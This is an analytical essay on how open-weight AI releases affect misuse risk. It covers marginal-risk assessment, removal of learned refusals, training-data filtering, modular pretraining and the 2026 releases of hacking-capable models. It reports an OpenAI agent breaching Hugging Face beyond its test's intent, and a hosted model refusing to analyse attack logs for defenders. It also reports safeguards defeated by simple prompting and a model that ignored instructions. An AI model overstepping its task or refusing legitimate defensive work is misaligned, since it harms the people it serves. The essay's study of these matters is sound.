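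Of these safeguards, only learned refusals come with the weights, and people can remove them quickly and cheaply. Casper and colleagues found thousands of text models online that people had altered to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues advise developers not to judge each kind of attacker separately, because a skilled team can strip a model of its refusals and publish the result, which would-be criminals without those skills can then use.

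The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which offers some protection against misuse. Many people run them through hosting companies, which know what models their customers use and could do some of the monitoring that the developer can't. Developers can also search public sites for altered versions, or hide an identifying pattern in the weights to help investigators trace copies. These measures help only with copies that somebody has made visible, and a determined user can remove the pattern.

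Some developers of open-weight models also put less effort into safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI on Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model refused none of the hacking and sensitive biology tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse more, which would at least have stopped casual users.

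Controls on closed models also fail. Researchers have removed safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some closed developers sell, although *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that a provider can detect this and cut off the customer. Filters are also less reliable when a request's purpose is unclear. For example, a programmer who asks a model to find flaws in software may want to repair or exploit them, and the request looks the same in either case. Closed models should therefore be compared with open ones as having controls that catch some misuse, rather than all of it, where open models have almost no controls.

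Licences add little control over misuse after a model is released. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open-weight models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports allegations that Chinese military researchers used them anyway.

### Why a corrected model does not work like a patch

People install security patches to protect themselves, but someone who misuses a model has no reason to install a correction. Suppose 100,000 people have downloaded a model and 100 of them want to use it for fraud. Even if the other 99,900 (99.9%) switch to a corrected version, the correction will not have prevented any of the fraud.

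Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, made it excessively flattering, and outsiders found that it sometimes encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version, so nobody could use the faulty one any more. It could not have withdrawn gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open-weight language models it released that August. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month.

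Accidents are easier to correct than misuse. A hospital that runs an open-weight model has as much reason to install a correction as the owner of a server. But someone has to tell the hospital that the correction exists, and if its engineers fine-tuned the old version, they have to repeat that work on the new one. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, even when the new examples are harmless, so the hospital's version may be less safe than the one the developer tested. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* describes this as a gap between what was evaluated and what people use, which widens as they make new versions from altered ones. Nobody has to test those versions before using them.

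Withdrawing an open-weight model can still be worthwhile. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* notes that closing the download page slows the model's spread, and that a safer and better replacement gives people a reason to switch. These measures work best on people who never meant any harm, so the decision to publish the weights matters much more than anything the developer does later.

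### Six steps for measuring what a release adds

Losing control matters only to the extent that it adds to the harm, which is the marginal risk that Zuckerberg asked developers to consider in July 2024. A few months earlier Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, had proposed a way of estimating it for one kind of misuse at a time:

1. Identify the threat: what the misuse is, how somebody would carry it out, and what skills and money they have.
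2. Establish how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given the existing risk and defences.
5. Consider how easily people could defend themselves against the addition, including with new defences.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left out at least one. Some had shown that an open model would give dangerous information but had not checked whether the same information was on the web. On their own, those studies could not show that open models had increased the risk, though the omissions did not make them wrong. The missing steps also explained why experts disagreed so sharply, since the experts were often answering different questions.

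A model's estimated added risk can depend on what it is compared with. The model may add a lot to what a criminal could do with a search engine but almost nothing to what he could do with a closed model whose filters are easy to evade. The estimate can also become outdated. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues rated the added risk from automated searches for software flaws as low, partly because they knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model for this, and because defenders had better access to their own systems. They stated that their rating assumed the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. The many flaws that AI found in curl and Linux two years later show why that assumption mattered.

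### AI-made sexual abuse images

Kapoor and colleagues applied the six steps to sexual images of real people made without their consent. Individuals or online groups usually make these images, and the victims include celebrities, classmates and former partners. The harm is older than open models. People had used Photoshop to make such images for years, and by 2020 users of one automated tool on the messaging service Telegram had made more than 100,000 such images of women. The main defences were laws against distributing the images and organisations that help victims get them removed from social networks.

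Open models made this considerably worse. Someone could adapt an image generator to depict a particular person, then share it for people with no picture-editing skill to use. Developers of closed generators could block such requests, but users of open ones could easily get around any safeguards. By early 2024, several cases with identifiable victims had been well documented. Kapoor and colleagues therefore found a considerable marginal risk.

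They were pessimistic about preventing abuse at the source, because many of the models run on a laptop or phone and are already widely available. They thought it was more realistic to act against versions made for abuse and against the images themselves. A site that hosts models can remove a version designed to undress people in images, and a social network can take down a picture. But some people will move to small or encrypted services where nobody removes anything, and better safeguards in new models will not affect the old ones.

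Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds sexual images of children and has them removed, write that altered open-weight image models have become the tools people most often use to make such images. The lists that helped LAION clean its dataset cover only images that someone has already reported, so checking against them misses newly made ones. Investigators also have to work out whether each image shows a real child who needs help, and Kapoor and colleagues warned that the number of images could overwhelm them.

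### Biological weapons

The same six steps give a much less certain answer for biological weapons. The main concern is individuals or small groups who want to cause mass deaths but lack the training, since a government with a weapons programme already employs experts. Much of the relevant science was already available in libraries and online before language models existed. These people would still need materials, equipment and practical laboratory skill, and each of these gives the authorities a chance to stop them. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is asking for part of a dangerous virus.

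Early tests found little marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 in which people with access to a language model did not do significantly better at finding information for a biological attack than people with only the internet. They also suspect that information is not the main obstacle to such an attack.

Both studies used models that are now very old. By 2025 the research organisation RAND was warning that the best language models were approaching the performance of experts in biology. The US National Academies of Sciences, which looked mainly at specialised tools such as those for designing proteins, was less worried. Özcan and colleagues compare the two reports and note that, according to both, an attacker would still need considerable expertise. That year Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protection because it could not rule out that the model would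 help someone make a biological weapon. DeepSeek's updated R1, which has open weights, did better than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. Such tests are a poor guide to skill in biology, but the comparison shows how soon a model like Opus 4 could be available to anyone.

Biological weapons are harder to defend against than the laboratory obstacles to making them suggest. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic argued that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. Anthropic has a commercial interest because it sells closed models, though in the same statement it opposed banning open ones and said that tests should settle the question. Its argument about timing has independent support, since the Covid-19 vaccines were developed exceptionally fast and millions of people still died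 before they could get one.

Open models clearly add to the problem of sexual images because an image generator produces the harmful material itself. The user types a description and gets the picture, and the harm follows when the user shares it or threatens someone with it. A language model can supply only part of what a biological attack requires, so its contribution depends on how much of the difficulty lies in the other parts. Researchers can count victims of AI-made images, but they have no known biological attack involving an open model to learn from. The worst outcome of a biological attack is also far more severe. A government could reasonably act against biological weapons on much weaker evidence, because waiting for proof might mean waiting for an epidemic.

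The six steps do not settle that choice. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, and that it covers only dangers somebody has already thought of. It can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If each new open model gives an attacker 5% more help than the one before it, no single release looks like a large step, but after ten releases the attacker is getting 63% more help than at the start. Tse and colleagues advise developers to review the cumulative trend as well as each model.

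### The American advice of 2024

In October 2023 President Biden ordered the US Commerce Department to report on AI models with widely available weights. In its July 2024 report, the department's telecommunications agency, the NTIA, concluded that there was not enough evidence either to justify restricting such models or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government to collect evidence about the models' risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and be ready to act if those signs appeared.

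The report recommended more than the summary "monitor, don't restrict" implies. It said the government should define which powerful models should be tested before their weights were published, and that the results should be as public as possible. It also recommended giving independent researchers access to some closed models, partly so that they could see what later open models might be able to do. This was a sensible response to weak evidence, provided that the monitoring was carried out.

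President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025. In August 2026 the government had a new voluntary programme for reviewing the safety of AI models, but it apparently left out open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). The 2024 report is therefore more useful as a record of what officials knew about the models of that time than as an assessment of current ones.

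### OpenAI attacks its own model

Developers can do some of this testing themselves. An ordinary safety test shows how a model behaves as its developer made it, but not how it might behave after someone alters it. OpenAI had planned to publish gpt-oss in the summer of 2025 but delayed it for more safety work, and its staff tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the model.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe how they trained private copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The biology version could search the web, and the hacking version practised breaking into test systems. The team compared both with other open and closed models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the two questions they wanted to answer.

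One question was whether an attacker could raise the model to what OpenAI calls "High" capability. In biology, this means roughly that the model could give a person with basic scientific training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered copies did not reach that level, and they did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was also below it. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the copies had not reached High capability.

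The other question was whether gpt-oss would significantly increase the biological knowledge available from open models. On most of the tests, another open-weight model already scored about the same or nearly as high. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to what open models could do in biology. In the version they published at a 2026 conference, they wrote that they believed the "net new harm" from the release was limited (Wallace et al., 2026).

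This was a much better test than most open-weight models get. OpenAI's staff had better training tools than nearly any criminal, so an attacker in 2025 would probably have done no better. But attackers can keep a model for years and later apply improved methods or connect it to new tools, which the test could not cover. OpenAI also set the threshold, ran the tests and made the decision. Its second question could miss a gradual increase across many developers' releases.

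### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Most efforts to make open models safer have focused on removing a dangerous ability after training. Researchers have developed methods to make a model "unlearn" a subject, but others have repeatedly recovered the knowledge with a little more training. A model that never learned the subject should be harder to misuse, since an attacker would have to teach it from scratch.

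Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in the 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford University. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They first removed text related to biological threats from the training data for some of the models. A quick search for suspicious terms flagged documents, and a small AI model then selected which of these to discard. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

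The filtered models knew much less about the sensitive topics and did as well as the others on unrelated tests. To simulate an attack, the researchers then trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training. An attacker could still corrupt them, but would have to find a large amount of specialised text and pay for the training.

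The method has several limits:

- A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it, for example by connecting it to a search engine. It lacks the knowledge but has kept the general ability to read and reason.
- It seems to work for a whole scientific field but not for attitudes, such as toxicity or a willingness to answer harmful requests. It also did poorly on some very narrow scientific topics.
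- Hacking and defending computers require much the same knowledge, so removing one would damage the other.
- The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and web text in hundreds of languages would be harder to sort.

Results also vary between developers. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI's filtering had little effect when Wallace's team tested it on gpt-oss. They can't say exactly why, because developers seldom disclose how much they removed or how much they spent on removing it. They also don't know whether a large model might infer something dangerous from harmless texts. Filtering is still the most promising of these safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute rates it as one of the two most important measures for open-weight models, along with a thorough audit by people who can alter the model.

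### Removable modules

Filtering can hinder legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher may need the virology that the developer left out. The developer could train one model with the virology and another without it, but with several sensitive subjects it would soon need many models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic tried to get the same result from a single training run.

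A language model passes each piece of text through a series of layers. In the new design, each layer has a large core, which is always active, and a small extra module for each sensitive subject. If h is the input to a layer, then the output is

core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. When the training text is about virology, the core and the virology module process it together. Training always adjusts the virology module but adjusts the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge ends up in the module. A developer can later delete the module and publish the rest.

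Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for secret code. They then scored how well each version predicted new text by comparing it with an ordinary model. A score of 0.6 means that the version does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through its training.

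The modular model closely matched separate models trained on filtered data, with about a fifth as much training. When half the training text had no subject labels, as would be the case for much web text, it unexpectedly removed the subjects more thoroughly than filtering did, scoring 0.60 on them compared with 0.85. The module already specialising in virology seems to have absorbed most of the unlabelled virology text, while a filter lets such text through to the whole model. A score of 0.60 does not necessarily mean that much knowledge of virology remained, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is ordinary scientific English.

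The separation improved as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion weights, which is encouraging, but the largest open-weight models are far bigger. Roland and colleagues also tested resistance to retraining with only about half a million tokens, while the *Deep Ignorance* team used up to 600 times as many. They say that an attacker with much more data should expect to recover some of the ability. They did not try the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, which might mix the subjects again. A module also cannot separate attack from defence where both depend on the same knowledge.

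If the method works on large models, it would suit open release well. A developer could publish the core and offer the virology module to approved scientists on its own servers. But a leak would end this restriction on access, so the developer would have to guard the module as carefully as a closed model.

### How few developers test for open release

Most developers of open-weight models have not adopted even the existing tests. In a study for RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 model families released from 2025 to April 2026. Their criteria for "proportional evaluation" are meant to cover the risks of open release that tests designed for closed models overlook. Only one family met criteria PE1 to PE4, and most met none of them.

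Tse and colleagues describe tests suited to open weights. The developer has to test copies that its own staff have altered, as OpenAI did, and check how much effort it takes to defeat the safeguards. It should compare the results with other models and existing tools, and repeat the relevant tests whenever it changes the data, the training or the way it releases the model. They would ask for the most intensive testing, including an outside audit, when an open model is more capable than any closed one, and only a simple evaluation when it is well behind the best.

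RAND's result describes what developers do and does not show that the other 36 families are dangerous. But it means the public usually has to trust the developer that a model is safe, or wait to see what happens. A company that tests carefully gains little if a competitor publishes a similar model without testing it.

### Releasing a model in stages

Several proposals are meant to keep some benefits of openness while postponing the public release of a model's weights, which a developer cannot reverse. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers publish most models freely but restrict a model that exceeds agreed safety limits and has clear scientific value. Approved researchers could download it, as they already can with sensitive medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment on it in a "sandbox", a closed environment that prevents them from copying its weights.

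Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full if the risk would be acceptable even after someone removed its safeguards. A yellow model gets a restricted or gradual release, perhaps starting with an online service. The developer suspends the release of a red model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually, giving selected security specialists access before it published the weights.

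A model released as an approved download can leak, as the first Llama did. A scientist working in a sandbox can do less with the model, but she cannot leak it, and the developer can watch what she does and end the trial if something goes wrong. For a model in the yellow zone, the sandbox therefore seems clearly better.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over nine months, and developers now have less time. NTIA noted in 2024 that research into a model's social effects usually takes weeks or months and sometimes years. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the best open-weight model as 93 days behind the best closed ones on 3 December 2026. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that open models were four to seven months behind in hacking, according to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026). These figures measure different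 things, but both suggest that one developer's caution keeps an ability from the public for months at most, unless other developers are cautious too.

Delaying a model's full release by a few months helps a lot against some kinds of misuse. If a new model is good at finding software flaws, the people who maintain important programs can use it first and publish patches before attackers get their own copies. Security researchers already handle dangerous flaws in much the same way, and this approach addresses the delay in repair that upset Anderson's balance between attackers and defenders. A few months is too short to develop and distribute a vaccine, so for biological weapons a staged release mainly gives the developer time to discover that it should not complete the release. For sexual images, waiting does little unless the developer uses the time to build better protection into the model,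 and older generators will remain available regardless.

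## The 2026 dispute over powerful downloadable models

In 2026 two AI developers tried to give the people who repair software a head start. Anthropic withheld a model that could break into computers from the public and let selected defenders use it first. Four months later, Z.ai held back the weights of a similar model for two weeks, then let everyone download them. Between the two releases, the US government cut off access to a closed model and debated banning open ones, while 25 companies and other organisations urged the government to learn from the history of open-source software.

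### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on sale. Earlier models could find flaws in programs, but an attacker also needs an exploit, code that uses a flaw to run commands or steal data. Anthropic's researchers thought Mythos Preview was more dangerous mainly because it reasoned better, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. The research group Epoch AI later combined the results of about fifteen hacking tests and agreed that the model was a major advance in writing exploits.

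Anthropic expected other developers, including less careful ones, to reach the same level soon. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model for defensive work and $100 million in credits to pay for it. SecureWorld's *Alert* reports that about 200 organisations received access and that they had found more than 10,000 flaws by late May. Chmura (2026), in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, predicted that attackers would increasingly exploit known flaws that users had not yet patched.

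Anthropic's lead over its closest competitor lasted less than a month. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had built a simulated company network that an attacker could take over in 32 steps. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in three of ten runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then succeeded in two of ten, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). But GPT-5.5 was also a closed model, so OpenAI kept control of it.

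### The Fable 5 order and GLM-5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Within days, according to *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* (Lambert, 2026), the US government imposed an export restriction that amounted to a ban. On 13 June Z.ai gave its paying subscribers a new model, GLM-5.2, and three days later it published the weights. Nathan Lambert, who researches openly published models, thought Z.ai had timed the release to take advantage of anger at Anthropic, which had built undisclosed safeguards into Fable 5 that affected AI researchers.

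The two events show how differently a government can act on closed and open models. It could cut off Fable 5's users by restricting one company, and could later restore their access. Fable 5 was on sale again by August, when Mozilla compared its price with those of open models. GLM-5.2 was released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and sell copies. An order to Z.ai could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

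Early reports said that GLM-5.2 was about as good as Mythos at finding flaws, and *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reported that it cost roughly half as much to run as leading American models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also warned in June about the spread of AI hacking. A column in Lawfare agreed and argued that governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. It called for less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and company systems.

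### Kimi K3 and the breach at Hugging Face

In July the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a paid service and promised to publish its weights at the end of the month. The model performed nearly as well as the best closed ones at a much lower price, and investors sold shares in Nvidia and other chipmakers, as they had after DeepSeek released R1. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government was examining Chinese models for stolen American technology and might impose sanctions, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic*.

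This alarm was mostly about competition. Kimi K3 was much less impressive at hacking. It failed to build a complete exploit for any of 41 flaws in a joint American and British test, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

The same month, an OpenAI agent broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's researchers had not intended the attack. The agent took tens of thousands of actions and reached some datasets and credentials. To work out what it had done, Hugging Face's staff gave their logs to a commercially hosted language model, which refused to analyse them on safety grounds. The staff then analysed the logs with GLM-5.2 on their own computers.

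A filter can easily make this mistake because logs of an attack are full of attack commands. Hugging Face also preferred a downloaded model because it did not want to send the passwords and private data in the logs to an outside company.

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that the breach reversed the story closed developers tell. A closed model had made the attack, guardrails had stopped another closed model from helping the victim, and an open model had provided the help needed. He is right that closed developers' safeguards can obstruct defenders. But a closed model without the usual filters, offered to vetted defenders, could also have analysed the logs. OpenAI already had such a model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which it had made more permissive in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). However, a defender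 would have needed approval before the emergency and would have had to send the passwords to OpenAI.

### The open letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, IBM, the Linux Foundation and 20 other organisations published "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". It begins with the programmers of the 1980s who rejected the belief that software could advance only if companies tightly controlled it. The organisations wrote that software from that movement now supports most of the internet, and that America faces a similar choice about AI.

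The signatories accepted that a developer cannot control weights after release and that altered versions are hard to trace. They still opposed a ban, arguing that more people could examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. They cited open-source software as evidence that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". They also argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models would be dangerous because each could fail or be breached in ways outsiders could not detect.

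Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good. He also thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition but wouldn't stop criminals, because the criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

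Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build better AI than America's and use it for military superiority or repression. Such a government could keep its best model private, so he wanted to keep advanced chips out of China and prevent large-scale distillation of American models. He also feared that people would use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, and that models would act against their developers' intentions. To address these risks, he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he mentioned modular training as one promising way to make open models safer. The tests would work only if China took part, and he thought it might, because biological attacks threaten it too.

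Amodei agreed with the letter that open weights increase competition and give customers more control. He disputed only its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely". The two sides were closer than the public argument suggested, since neither wanted a ban and both wanted narrow laws against the improper copying of closed models.

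Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in the September edition of its report on open-source AI that Washington had debated a ban and decided against one. In mid-August, the government still seemed to be considering other ways to regulate open models as they approached the abilities of closed ones, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### What each side stood to gain

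Nvidia sells chips both to people who run open models and to the companies that train closed ones. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Axios that "free AI should be great for chips". Nvidia would lose customers under Amodei's proposal to keep chips out of China. Other signatories also benefit from cheap models. Hugging Face hosts them, Perplexity and Replit build products on them, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backs start-ups that would otherwise pay Anthropic or OpenAI. Another signatory, CrowdStrike, sells protection against hackers.

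Anthropic sells access to closed models, and open models push its prices down. It did not ask for a ban, but limits on chips and distillation would slow its Chinese competitors. Mandatory tests could be harder for an open model to pass, since a fair test has to assume that users will remove its safeguards. OpenAI has the same interest. Three days after Z.ai announced its next open-weight model, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with advanced hacking skills.

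Z.ai profited from the attention its free models attracted. Its market value rose from $7 billion at its stock market listing in January to $65 billion on 17 July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million, according to *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI sells no models, but it is part of a government that wants American companies to stay ahead. Nearly everyone in the dispute had a reason to exaggerate, so measurements by several testers are more useful than any one company's account.

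### GLM-5.3 and a two-week delay

On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained specifically to find flaws, letting it practise in controlled environments. It said the model was so good at this that it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Until then, only selected security partners could use the most sensitive features. A researcher at Concordia AI said they knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

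Z.ai presented the release as help for defenders, writing that an open world "must also have an open shield". The company offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers and said its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, some about 40 years old. Reports differ on the flaws' severity. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of them as medium to high, while Axios reported more than 1,000 as critical or high.

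Two weeks is not long to deal with so many flaws. Some of them were in the Linux kernel, whose maintainers were already struggling with the number of reports. During the delay, Z.ai had time to test its model and its partners gained some experience with it, but most users could not have had time to update.

### How far open models were behind

Testers measured the gap in several ways. In July AISI and CAISI tested GLM-5.2. In August Z.ai published its own GLM-5.3 results, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Anthropic and the security company Irregular tested the model after the weights came out.

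| Tester | Open model and task | Result | Closed model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2: 70 separate hacking tasks | About equal | Opus 4.6, four months older |
| AISI, July | GLM-5.2: attack on a simulated company network | About equal | Opus 4.5, nearly seven months older |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2: points on ExploitBench | 21.4% | Mythos Preview, 57.2% |
| Z.ai, August | GLM-5.3: points on ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5, 78.0% |
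| Anthropic, September | GLM-5.3: working exploits in 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview, 56 |
| Irregular, October | GLM-5.3: 13 attacks with several stages | 3 completed at least once | Leading closed models did better |

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures an open model's lag by finding a closed model with similar scores and counting the months between their releases. The 70 tasks ranged from puzzles for a technically minded beginner to problems for someone with ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier at every level of difficulty. AISI also tested models on a simulated network of about 20 computers, which it estimated a human expert would need 20 hours to take over. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 of the 32 steps and then stalled,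 finishing about level with the older Opus 4.5.

AISI concluded that open models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It considered the network test weaker evidence because it had only a few such networks, and a model that stalled might have lacked the hacking skill or just lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no defenders. AISI did not try very hard to get the best performance from the open models, so they may have been slightly closer than it estimated.

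Lower prices made the open models more appealing. At advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model. V4-Pro was weaker at attacking the network, but about 70 runs with it cost as much as one with Opus.

CAISI used ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs programs on web pages. The model receives a flawed version of the software and the patch that corrects it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It gets points for partial progress, such as crashing the program or reading memory it should not be able to reach. Because the model has the patch, the test closely resembles an attack on people who have not yet installed a published patch. Anderson's balance between attackers and defenders does not hold in that situation.

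GLM-5.2 scored well under half as much as Mythos Preview on this test. The early reports that it had matched Mythos were therefore about finding flaws, not exploiting them. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's score, if Z.ai's figure is comparable with CAISI's. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as GLM-5.2 at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

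GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview performed similarly in Anthropic's count. GLM-5.3 had 50 successes (12.2%) and Mythos Preview had 56 (13.7%). If every attempt were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least this much about half the time. Attempts on the same flaw are not really independent, so the comparison is even less precise than that suggests. But the result agrees with the points in the table, where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview and remained well behind Mythos 5. Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking in September.

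Irregular's test was harder because the model had to carry out an attack with several stages. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. An attacker who can repeat an attempt cheaply may need only one success, though against a real company each failure also risks discovery. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which could be a problem for its users whatever their aims.

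### What restricted access bought

Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April, and GLM-5.3's weights were due around 28 August. For about 143 days, attackers had no downloadable model that was comparably good at building exploits. The gap was shorter for finding flaws, lasting only 70 days, until 16 June, if the early comparisons of GLM-5.2 were right.

Project Glasswing's restrictions account for only part of the 143 days. Most of them passed because closed developers did not release their weights and open developers needed time to catch up. Even if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to everyone through a filtered service in April, as Huang thought it should, criminals would not have had the weights. Glasswing members' advantage lasted at most 63 days, until Anthropic released Fable 5, and OpenAI had a comparable model within a month.

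The figure of more than 10,000 counts flaws discovered, not repaired, and the number repaired in that time is much harder to determine. If each report takes one working day to assess and repair, which is within the range that curl's maintainers reported for assessment alone, 10,000 reports would mean about 50 working days for each of Glasswing's 200 organisations. A bank or chipmaker can assign a few engineers to that work, but a volunteer who maintains a library in the evenings cannot.

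Installing the fixes takes even longer in some places. The programmer jyn, in *a year to fix security*, points out that critical systems may need an on-site technician or a staged update to avoid an interruption, and that a patched Linux kernel does not protect a power grid running Windows Server 2012. The flaws that Z.ai's models found in widely used projects also suggest that much remained to be fixed in August, although some of them may already have been on Glasswing's list. The head start probably helped large software companies most and operators of old equipment least.

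### Do more eyes produce safeguards?

Outsiders examined GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 quickly and without needing permission. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have given it a specially prepared version. CAISI found that the model's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with an openly criminal purpose, even when testers added tricks meant to get round its refusals, but it refused none of ten tasks that simply required building an exploit. An attacker could get help by not saying what the exploit was for.

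GLM-5.3 had more safeguards, including a filter for risky requests and monitoring of the model's work, but these two run on Z.ai's servers and do not protect the downloaded weights. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in Anthropic's simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic made this comparison, which favours its own model, and a skilled attacker would retrain an open model instead of relying on prompts. The safeguards' high failure rates matter mainly because they mean an attacker needs very little skill.

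This is strong evidence that having more people examine a model uncovers weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that it produces safeguards. CAISI's report could help Z.ai train its next model to refuse exploit-building requests, but it could not change the copies of GLM-5.2 that people already had. The letter's signatories could point out that some research on safeguards needs open weights, and AISI says this is true of part of its own work. That research can improve later models, including closed ones, without making the released model safe.

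The appeal to open-source history is more convincing when applied to ordinary software. The letter also says that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. A maintainer who uses GLM-5.3 to find a flaw in her own program can patch it and send the patch to her users. Linux's methods work here because AI is helping people inspect code, whereas the safeguards in question are part of a model's weights. Amodei was right to reject the general claim, but open models do strengthen the older open-source practice of finding and fixing flaws in code.

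### Does wide access favour defenders?

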